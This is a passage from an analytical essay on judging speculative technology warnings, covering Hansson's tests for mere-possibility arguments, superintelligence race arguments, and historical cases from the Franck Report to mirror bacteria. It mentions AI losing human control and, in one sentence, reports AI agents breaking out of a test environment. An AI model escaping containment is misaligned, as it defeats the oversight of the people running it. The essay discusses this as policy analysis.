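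Whether speculation wastes attention depends partly on whether it displaces work on more pressing problems. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, complained that ethicists were discussing the privacy of thoughts that no machine could read and mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, which could greatly help patients with Parkinson's disease but could also alter moods and even personalities. But the amount of ethical research was evidently not fixed. Nordmann and Rip counted at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports on nanotechnology's ethical and social aspects, six years after other researchers had complained of a shortage. Funders can pay for more ethicists, but a minister's time is limited, so the objection to speculation is stronger when a speculative warning competes for a government's attention.

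### Unlikely but disastrous

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on speculation would rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* quotes her central argument that some very unlikely events would be so bad that the best course of action includes preparing for them. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion, which would justify a fair amount of preparation. Roache's own example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Opponents had gone to court to stop it because of an extremely slim chance that it would destroy the Earth.

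Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who works on risk, answered that particles from space strike the planet all the time with energies equal to or higher than the collider's. His answer refutes the example but not Roache's principle. Physicists could give this answer only because some of them had taken the possibility seriously enough to examine it, which cost far less than abandoning the collider would have. Justifying a study therefore takes much less evidence than justifying a ban.

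Roache's argument still depends on a probability, even one as vague as "extremely slim". Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics* quotes a more recent writer who argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. The multiplication is correct, but someone has to show where the 1 per cent came from. If nobody can, the possible disaster doesn't settle what to do, since acting might cause a different disaster that is just as bad.

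Lin and Allhoff, whom Hansson also quotes, suggested that because people once thought telephones, aeroplanes and personal computers impossible or impractical, it is perhaps prudent to treat most possibilities as reasonable until someone proves otherwise. But their list contains only inventions that arrived. Kahn and Wiener drew up their 1967 list in advance, and fewer than half of its innovations had arrived by 2000.

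Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, defends speculation on narrower ground. He accepts speculation about distant futures if people examine what kind of knowledge lies behind it and don't present the results as applied ethics. He calls this work explorative philosophy. It may help people understand what they now mean by a human being, without providing policy advice. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* adds that such work can identify research questions and settle concepts before a technology becomes imminent. In 2007 Nordmann's examples of "if and then" included the idea of holding machines responsible under criminal law. AI agents have since broken out of a test environment at OpenAI, so lawyers could now benefit from some of that groundwork.

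Nordmann was also too quick to dismiss a warning about AI. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false. Bostrom's caution looks sensible now that even the slower forecasts centre on about that year. Nordmann did suggest that we can recognise a realistic scenario by whether somebody is already funding research based on it. Human-level AI met that criterion by 2010, when the founders of DeepMind set up a company to pursue it, so the criterion would have left time for a debate. But with nuclear fission, the point of no return may have passed before any government was paying for a bomb.

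His charge still applies to anyone who goes straight from "could" to a burdensome demand without reason to think the condition will be met. It deserves more weight when the speaker benefits from the assumption. Nordmann and Rip observed that nanotechnology's most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical debate about it, because such debate made the technology look more powerful.

### The unloaded pistol

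Hansson wanted a way to sort these arguments when nobody can supply a probability. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion about what to do only from the fact that something could happen. In the negative version, A can lead to B and B should not happen, so nobody should do A. In the positive version, A can lead to B and B should happen, so somebody should do A.

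An argument from mere possibility can be a good one. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but the visitor should still listen. Hansson compares this with a demand to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because they might be toxic after many years of use. Those devices might also cure diseases better than any existing treatment. Pulling the trigger has no such benefit, so the mere possibility of a bullet is enough reason not to do it. Almost every technology that people want to build has more potential benefit than that.

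People can also invent as many mere possibility arguments as they like. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has happened to mention, or picking those that support a conclusion already reached. The selection is most likely to be biased when one side has more money or passion than the other. He proposes two tests.

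In the test of alternative effects, one looks for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. For instance, insect-sized flying robots could carry out military attacks, but they could also gather intelligence, and war may become less likely if rival states know more about each other. A critic might reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and a defender might answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't say which side is right, but by this point both have had to state their assumptions.

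To apply the test of alternative causes, we check whether the same result, or an equally important one, could occur without the action. Critics of nanotechnology feared a "nano divide" between people with access to it and people without. Any useful technology could create such a divide, including whatever would be funded in its place, so the fear is no reason to single out nanotechnology. Supporters' hope that nanotechnology would provide cheap desalination fails the same test, because biotechnology might provide it just as well.

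In both tests, "no less plausible" includes cases where nobody can tell which result is more plausible. If the opposite result is only equally important, the two arguments cancel out. A warning that fails a test therefore loses its support, but the failure does not show that the technology is safe.

Studies found no difference in autism rates between people who had the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, and people who did not. Hansson notes that nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism by which the vaccine could cause autism. Some campaigners still insist that it might, but this is a bare possibility. It fails both tests because it is equally possible that the vaccine protects against autism, or that strawberry ice cream causes it.

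In 2011 Hansson made the tests part of a five-step procedure:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to refute some of them and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are, giving more weight to effects that are novel, have no limit in space or time, or interfere with complex systems.
5. Imagine looking back from each way things might turn out, and choose a course that would still be defensible.

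A gene drive that doesn't fade is new, could cross a continent and alters an ecosystem. It therefore has all the features in the fourth step and deserves close scrutiny. Under the fifth step, the government must also consider the harm a ban could do. If it forbids the release, it must be able to defend that choice to parents whose children die of malaria.

Looking back is also useful because a precaution can be hard to undo. In the early 1980s, countries around the world barred men who have sex with men from ever donating, to keep HIV out of the blood supply. Blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but Hansson found in 2020 that many countries still had one.

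### "Stop it" and "build it first"

Suppose two advisers counsel a government on superintelligence without giving any probabilities. One says that everyone must stop developing it before it is too late, and the other says that the country must build it before a rival does.

The adviser who wants to stop development argues that superintelligence could lead to a permanent loss of human control, and that this must not happen. Under the test of alternative effects, the government looks for a good result of development that is at least as plausible and as urgent. Cures for major diseases are plausible enough but less urgent. Many people would die during a delay, but the cures could still come later, whereas nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control. Saving humanity from some other catastrophe, such as an engineered plague, would be as urgent. If the government knows only that superintelligence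 could prevent such a catastrophe and could also cause a permanent loss of control, the warning fails the test.

The adviser can defend the warning by giving reasons for it. Superintelligence can save humanity from a plague only if the plague is coming, weaker tools are inadequate, and the system does what people need. A loss of control would usually rule out the last condition. If nobody yet knows how to align such a system, the government has a specific reason to find the loss of control more plausible than the rescue. But the adviser is then making a claim about alignment research, which other experts can dispute.

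Under the test of alternative causes, the government asks whether people would be just as likely to lose control if development stopped. The answer depends on who stops. If one country stops and its rival carries on, people may lose control anyway, so the warning is a poor argument for stopping alone. If everyone stops, there will be no superintelligence to lose control to, so the warning passes the test. But people could still drift into dependence on ordinary AI, so anyone whose main worry is the soft point of no return needs a different remedy.

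The adviser who wants to build first argues that doing so can prevent a hostile rival from dominating the world. Applying the test of alternative effects reveals at least two possible bad results. The country could lose control of its own system, which would be at least as bad as domination by the rival. Its programme could also help the rival, who might steal the design or speed up in response. The argument fails unless the adviser has reason to think the country can keep its programme secret and its system under control.

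The government applies the test of alternative causes by asking whether it could avoid domination without building anything. The rival may be far from succeeding. An agreement with inspections, controls on specialised chips or a threat of retaliation might also hold it back. If these alternatives look about as promising as a race, the government has a reason to do something about the rival but no particular reason to build.

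Both pieces of advice depend on what the rival would do if this country stopped. Suppose someone will certainly build superintelligence if this country carries on, and whoever builds it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the rival has a 90 per cent chance of building it anyway, stopping alone cuts the risk of losing control only from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, and probably leaves the rival in front. If the rival has only a 30 per cent chance of building it, the risk falls to 3 per cent. The two advisers could agree about the technology and still disagree about how the rival would respond. In that case, good intelligence on the rival's programme would help the government more than another study of what superintelligence might do.

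### Taking a warning apart

A government needs one kind of expert to check an adviser's claims about alignment and another to check claims about a rival's intentions. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, found a similar mixture of claims in developers' promises. They thought the "reality checks" that Nordmann and Rip had called for concentrated too much on whether a device would work. Developers usually also claim that people will use the device in a certain way and that the result will be desirable, and each of these claims needs its own kind of check.

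One example is a chip that would let men test their fertility at home by counting sperm cells as they pass between electrodes. An outsider can check whether the chip is feasible by visiting the laboratory or reading technical journals, where researchers discuss problems that a press release leaves out. The chip's developers did not consider it accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests. To check how people would use it, the outsider can take gynaecologists, nurses and patients through each step and ask where it might go wrong. Claims that a technology is desirable often hide a conflict of values. Patients might want the freedom to skip a visit to the gynaecologist, while doctors might feel responsible for assessing the quality of the test.

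Lucivero and colleagues found that claims about feasibility tend to be too speculative, while claims about desirability are not speculative enough. Developers imagine new machines but assume that morality will stay the same, even though the contraceptive pill, for example, changed what people thought about sex. People who give warnings can make the same mistake by judging a machine-dependent society entirely by present tastes. But later approval isn't good evidence that a change was harmless, because people who can no longer do without a machine have a strong motive to tell themselves that they like it.

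A warning of a fait accompli makes more claims than a promise does, including that the harm will be permanent and that action now would prevent it. The table gives invented estimates from two advisers. Each percentage is the probability that a claim is true if all the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Who could check it | Worried adviser | Sceptical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is physically possible | Natural scientists | 99% | 99% |
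| Engineers can build it within twenty years | Engineers, forecasters with a good record | 80% | 60% |
| Somebody will build it if nobody intervenes | Investors, intelligence analysts | 90% | 90% |
| It will do serious harm | Safety researchers, likely users and bystanders | 30% | 5% |
| The harm will be irreversible | Economists, regulators | 50% | 50% |
| Action now would prevent it | Officials, diplomats | 40% | 40% |
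| All six are true | | 4.3% | 0.5% |

The last row, the product of the others, is the chance that acting now would avert a permanent harm. The worried adviser's figure is eight times the sceptic's. Most of that gap comes from the claim about serious harm, where the advisers differ by a factor of six. They differ much less about whether engineers can build the technology, so a better estimate of when it will arrive would do little to reduce their disagreement.

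A warning fails if any one of its claims is false, however terrible the predicted outcome. In 1969, some people feared that polywater, an alleged form of water, would turn all the natural water on Earth into itself and end life. The warning failed on the first claim in the table, because scientists soon showed that polywater did not exist.

The multiplication can also mislead. Anyone who wants a small answer can keep adding steps, since ten claims at 80 per cent each come to only 11 per cent. The figures are sound only if each one assumes that the earlier claims are true. People often forget this and set the later figures too low. If engineers had built a superintelligence, for example, their success would be evidence of how powerful the system was, and so of how much harm it could do. The harm might also arrive by a route that isn't in the table, which would make the total too low.

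### Warnings that change the outcome

What people say about a technology can affect whether anybody builds it, though it can't make the technology physically possible. Nordmann pointed out that the computer industry used Moore's law as a roadmap. Companies planned around the prediction, which helped make it true. A warning that a rival is bound to build a weapon can also be self-fulfilling, if the government starts its own programme and the rival responds with another. The claim that nobody can stop a technology can have the same effect if it discourages the people who could have stopped it. Nordmann criticised a 2006 newspaper headline that there was "no stop-button" in human re-engineering, because it made the technology sound like a force of nature when its progress depended on investment and public acceptance.

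To learn whether a prediction about a rival was self-fulfilling, historians would have to establish when and why the rival decided to build the weapon. Knowing that it built the weapon isn't enough, because it might have done so without the prediction.

Other warnings are followed by no harm because people act on them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a warning is sound, meaning that the harm is certain unless somebody acts, and a 50 per cent chance that it is a false alarm. The government takes measures that would prevent the harm 90 per cent of the time, and no harm follows. Since no harm would ever follow a false alarm, the official should lower the chance that the warning was sound, but only slightly, from 50 per cent to 47. If the government had done nothing, the absence of harm would have proved that the warning was a false alarm.

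When a predicted harm doesn't happen, people whose warnings were groundless can claim as much credit as people whose warnings were sound. It helps if those giving warnings say beforehand what will happen, and by when, if nobody acts. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have roughly this form, since they assume no deliberate slowdown. But if governments impose a slowdown, nobody will find out whether the forecasts were right.

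Investigators can still examine the claims that the response didn't affect. For example, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, but chemists can still test whether chlorine destroys ozone. If the harm stays within national borders, investigators can also compare countries that acted with countries that did not. That comparison wouldn't work for a gene drive that crosses a continent or a superintelligence that nobody controls, because the harm would also reach the countries that acted.

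## How have past warnings of this kind turned out?

Scientists have warned several times since the 1940s that a technology would soon be beyond anyone's control, and some of those warnings are now old enough to check. Checking them involves more than finding out whether the harm came, because people can be right about a technology and wrong about what action would achieve.

### The appeals against a nuclear arms race

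The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to prevent a nuclear arms race before anyone had a bomb. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project before it was finished. He thought Stalin would be less likely to trust an offer of joint control once the United States had the weapon. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure Bohr was not leaking information about it.

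The physicist Leo Szilard made a similar case in May 1945 to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Two weeks later, Szilard and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory set out the argument in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They warned that without an international agreement the nuclear arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. They argued that neither secrecy nor control of the known uranium deposits would protect the United States for long, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics and a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had its own uranium.

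The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before using it on Japan. It argued that this made sense even if an agreement to control nuclear weapons was hopeless. If a race was coming anyway, the United States would gain by starting it later, since it could have a substantial stockpile in five or six years. The proposal therefore held whether or not an agreement was possible, but it relied on the report's doubt that the first bombs would make Japan surrender.

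Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June but did not see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, because an aide falsely said Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum. Stimson and his advisers, who included Robert Oppenheimer, found the recommendations unpersuasive, as Arms Control Wonk (2011) recounts. Four physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard collected about seventy signatures on a petition to President Truman, but it did not reach him before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

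Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the attack. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005) calls the Franck Report a prescient warning that officials ignored.

The Franck Report's other predictions were less accurate. It described a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT as ten years away, but the United States dropped one of about that size on Nagasaki two months later. By 1954 it had tested one about 750 times as powerful. Ten years after the report, the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs but only about a tenth as many warheads as the United States, so whether it had caught up depends on the measure. The report also warned that a country would be tempted to strike first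 because its victim would struggle to retaliate. Missile-carrying submarines later removed much of that temptation, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Bohr and Franck were right that an arms race was coming, but nobody knows whether their advice would have prevented it, and it may already have been too late. Soviet spies had told Stalin about the Manhattan Project before Bohr met Churchill, and Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943. The United States proposed international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Because that offer came after Hiroshima, it did not test what Bohr and Franck had proposed, but the rejection is some evidence that an agreement would have been hard to reach a year earlier.

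### The ozone layer

In June 1974, Molina and Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. They estimated that CFCs last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere, so the damage would continue for decades after people stopped making them. Waiting for unmistakable damage before acting would therefore lead to much more of it. Molina and Rowland did not say when it would be too late to act.

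The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers kept finding other uses for them. Official American estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell from more than 15 per cent in 1979 to less than 5 per cent in 1984. A government that relied on those estimates would have become less concerned at the wrong time. In 1985 British scientists reported that about 40 per cent of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring, which no model had predicted.

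In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC use in industrial countries by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase CFCs out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, the ozone over Antarctica should recover to its 1980 level by about 2066. A presentation from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate, based on models of a world without the treaty, that the action begun in 1987 prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

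Governments could also detect violations. In 2018 scientists noticed that the atmospheric concentration of one banned CFC was falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions then dropped.

Sceptics continued to dispute the warning about the ozone layer even after it had succeeded. A book published in 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol, presented the layer's destruction as an exaggerated scare. The longest list of alleged false alarms that anyone has checked includes this claim.

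### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that governments had regulated something harmless. They looked up what scientific panels had since concluded about each. They classed only four as false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence justified at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk did not exist.

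| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone loss |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

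Most of the study's cases came from books by critics of regulation, who presumably chose the examples they thought strongest. About a third turned out to be real dangers, which damages the critics' argument.

The list of 88 warnings is a poor guide to how often warnings are false, because it is not a sample of all warnings and leaves out needless rules that nobody complained about. Hansen and Tickner's definition also keeps the count of false alarms down to 4. They exclude the MMR scare, a false alarm in the ordinary sense, because no government stopped using the vaccine. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless and all 11 unregulated alarms were groundless, the total would be 47, more than half the list. The true number is probably well above 4 and well below 47, and Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their conclusion that false alarms are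 "few and far between" compared with missed warnings is therefore too strong. The missed warnings they had in mind came from case studies that editors had chosen because somebody had missed a warning.

One of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, killing one. It resembled the virus that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that a new strain usually appeared at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next. To vaccinate everybody before winter, the government had to order the vaccine by spring. President Ford decided to order it, saying, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it."

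One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others reportedly dismissed the idea during a break in the meeting, because distribution would take too long. They had some reason to worry, since in the 1957 epidemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the big outbreaks began.

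The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme in December after reports of a rare nerve disorder, by which time about 40 million people had been vaccinated. There had been 107 cases of the disorder, six of them fatal, and it was more common among vaccinated people. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and another $83 million on compensation. Storing the vaccine instead of giving it to people would have saved little of the programme spending but avoided most of the injuries. But if the virus had returned, keeping the vaccine in storage would have led to deaths, and Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was clearly wrong on the evidence he had.

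### Self-replicating machines

Warnings about things that nobody has yet built are harder to score than those on Hansen and Tickner's list, whose subjects, such as saccharin and swine flu, already existed when people raised the alarm. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could build copies of itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to make, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours, and in less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of material. An accidental release might be irreversible within hours. Drexler thought that some country would develop the technology anyway, so he wanted responsible countries to develop it first and prepare defences, rather than abandon it.

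Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion in a magazine essay in 2000. He doubted that any defence would work and saw "relinquishment", meaning limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, as the only realistic alternative. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas quotes the essay in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022).

Governments did not relinquish anything, and the United States began a large nanotechnology programme at about the same time, mainly for new materials and electronics. In 2004 Britain's national academies of science and engineering concluded that self-replicating machines were too remote to concern regulators. Drexler himself partly withdrew the warning that year. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that tiny factories would not need to copy themselves, and that a runaway replicator would be difficult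 to build and would have to be built deliberately.

Forty years after the book, nobody has built such a machine. It may be impossible or too difficult, or the people who could have tried may have seen no profit in it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology as a plausible but uninvestigated case of restraint. The fear of an accident looks like a false alarm, mostly because the person who raised it found a reason to think so. Somebody might still build one on purpose. Joy's advice would have done harm if governments had applied it to all of nanotechnology, which later provided, among other things, the fatty particles that carry the genetic material in some covid-19 vaccines.

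### Gene-edited babies

The technology to edit human embryos arrived while people were still discussing the rules. CRISPR had made gene editing cheap, and a change made in an embryo can pass to all of that person's descendants. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society, but they had no power to stop anyone. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited the practice but carried no criminal penalty.

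In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. A third child was born in 2019, and at the end of that year a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China made the practice a crime in 2021, and that year an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) published recommendations for overseeing it.

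Nobody has since confirmed another such birth. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, cites human genetic modification as a technology that countries barely pursue, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. This restraint may not last. In 2025, three scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing, while Preventive, a Californian start-up, announced that it had raised about $30 million to research it.

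The warning before 2018 failed to prevent the first case, but the reaction to that case seems to have discouraged others. The initial failure was tolerable because the harm was limited to three children and any descendants. A ban that works only after someone has broken it would be useless against an organism that spreads.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins and DNA each use only one form. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, and some scientists fear that immune systems, predators and viruses would fail to recognise it. If so, it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

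BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* dates the first warning about mirror life to 1992. It had little effect, and public funders in the United States, China and Europe supported early research on mirror biology, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published another warning in *Science*. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had worked on creating mirror life, and the group believed that nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria. Experts estimate that the technology is 10 to 30 years away.

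The response to warnings about mirror life has been quick, considering that mirror life does not exist. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the WHO explained in February 2026 why it could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. It also reports that a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two private funders have said they won't fund work aimed at mirror organisms. In March the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing. But the moratorium is only a recommendation, and the funders' promises are voluntary. In July a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention was still only one of several ideas under discussion.

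Restraint seems to sacrifice little in this case. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a later warning and runs a company that works with mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful. It is harder to decide where researchers should stop. Some would stop at a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles a cell's proteins, but others think it would be a useful tool. Oehm would not draw the line "just before the final bad outcome", because a small breach would then put everyone at risk. Stopping earlier gives regulators more lead time but rules out more potentially useful research.

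Scientists also disagree about the danger. One expert quoted in Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) answered "Not at all", because nobody has come close to making it. That is a reason to think there is time, but it does not answer a warning about what to do before anyone comes close. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, has a better objection. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Views also varied at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), where one participant pointed out that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat is missing.

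Researchers can gather some of that evidence without making anything dangerous. They can test how immune systems react to mirror molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, is offering grants for this. In November, Nield (2026) reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* a possible way to detect mirror life, which remains hypothetical. Detection would help people respond to a release but would not reverse it. This warning has led to more precaution in two years than its predecessor did in thirty, but it is too early to say whether the precaution was necessary.

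### Climate deadlines

Climate campaigners have often given the public a deadline. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years away, if it continued at the current rate. Newspapers announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how this happened. Governments had agreed to prevent "dangerous" climate change and expressed the danger as a temperature. Scientists converted the temperature into how much carbon dioxide people could still emit, and then into the time left before they emitted it. Each step was reasonable, but by the end the earliest year in the IPCC's range had become the deadline for avoiding catastrophe.

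The number attracted attention because 12 years is much easier for most people to understand than a gigatonne. Asayama and colleagues accept that it contributed to the sense of urgency behind the school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency.

Critics of setting a deadline for limiting global warming to 1.5°C expected it to do harm later. Governments may try to extend the deadline instead of meeting it. They could let the temperature exceed 1.5°C for a while, provided that it comes back down, or reflect sunlight away from the Earth to hold the temperature steady while carbon dioxide accumulated. Somebody would then have to remove the carbon dioxide or keep reflecting sunlight indefinitely. A deadline can also make people judge every policy by whether it meets a numerical target, and neglect whether it is fair. If the date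 passes without disaster, people may stop believing climate scientists.

Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) describes an earlier deadline. In a 2017 essay, seven prominent figures argued that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions were still rising, or even level, after 2020. The pandemic cut emissions in 2020, but they then rose to new records. Taken literally, the essay has held up fairly well for the 1.5°C goal, which is now almost out of reach, but it was too pessimistic about staying well below 2°C. Wagner and Samaras probably had this in mind when they called the 12-year deadline both wrong and right in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*

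2024 was the first year more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average, although the IPCC uses a twenty-year average to judge whether the threshold has been crossed. Mike Hulme, a geographer who co-wrote the 2019 article, told the news site Grist that the goal had been "99 percent impossible" from the start and that there was no cliff edge at 1.5°C or 2°C. He feared that people would now become cynical. His fear is plausible, but neither he nor the article measured whether a missed deadline reduces trust. The gain in attention is easier to document than the loss of credibility, partly because journalists report on protests more readily than on indifference.

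### Are useful technologies always built?

The strong claim that nobody can stop a useful technology is false, but some people use it to dismiss all such warnings. Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies to one example, a post by the automation company Mechanize titled "The future of AI is already written". Grace lists technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, gene drives and several kinds of medical research. American regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Economic pressure to develop a technology can also be surprisingly weak, even when nobody resists the technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

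Maas has collected more cases in a list of about 160 candidates, many of which need further study. One is a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that any such list is probably too short, because the weapons governments decided against are remembered much less well than the ones they built, if at all. People also tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked.

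Some technologies that seem to have been stopped were abandoned at least partly for practical reasons. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to buyers who considered petrol cars more masculine, but petrol cars also had a much longer range. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also expensive, and military planners had missiles instead. Other cases were only delays. Tokugawa Japan restricted firearms for about 250 years but rearmed after foreign warships arrived. A case counts as evidence against inevitability only if somebody could have built the technology, expected to gain from it and held back for another reason.

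AI Impacts looks for cases close to this standard. It has investigated three.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners who opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Bans, costly safety rules and local protest |
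| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during covid-19 | Medical ethics and the boards that enforce it |

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* identifies uncertainty about who would have made the money as the main weakness of these cases. A vaccine company that finished a month earlier would have saved many lives but might not have earned much more. The cases therefore show that societies can forgo large public benefits, but they are weaker evidence that a company will give up a large private one. They also show that societies can hold back a technology even when doing so is a mistake. AI Impacts thinks American rules on nuclear safety are far too strict, and people died because vaccines took longer to test.

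The number of countries that hold back matters less if one is enough to cause the harm. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. That is a success for nuclear weapons, because the danger of nuclear war grows with the number of countries that could start one, but it would be a failure for a technology that is disastrous the first time somebody builds it. If 35 governments had such programmes and decided independently, each would need a 98 per cent chance of giving up for there to be an even chance that none succeeded. AI Impacts makes the same point about AI, where a single powerful system might endanger everyone.

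### A broken treaty

Governments can also publicly give up a technology while secretly developing it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing or possessing them, came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal charge of the treaty. At about the same time, it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

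The Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme in 1978, when anyone listing successfully restrained technologies would probably have put biological weapons near the top. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. A senior scientist from the programme defected in 1989, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

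The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Any well-equipped laboratory can measure CFCs in the air, but a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could cheat more easily, and its leaders could justify cheating by their suspicion that the Americans were doing the same. It is reasonable to believe that nobody is now working on mirror bacteria, but that belief rests on what scientists publish and tell each other, which would not have revealed Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program.

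### What the record can support

Historians can't use these cases to work out how often such warnings are right. Suppose 40 out of 100 warnings are sound, governments act on half of the sound ones, and action prevents the harm 90 per cent of the time. Harm then follows 22 warnings, made up of the 20 sound ones that governments ignored and 2 where action failed. Someone who treats the other 78 as false alarms will conclude that 22 per cent of the warnings were sound, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

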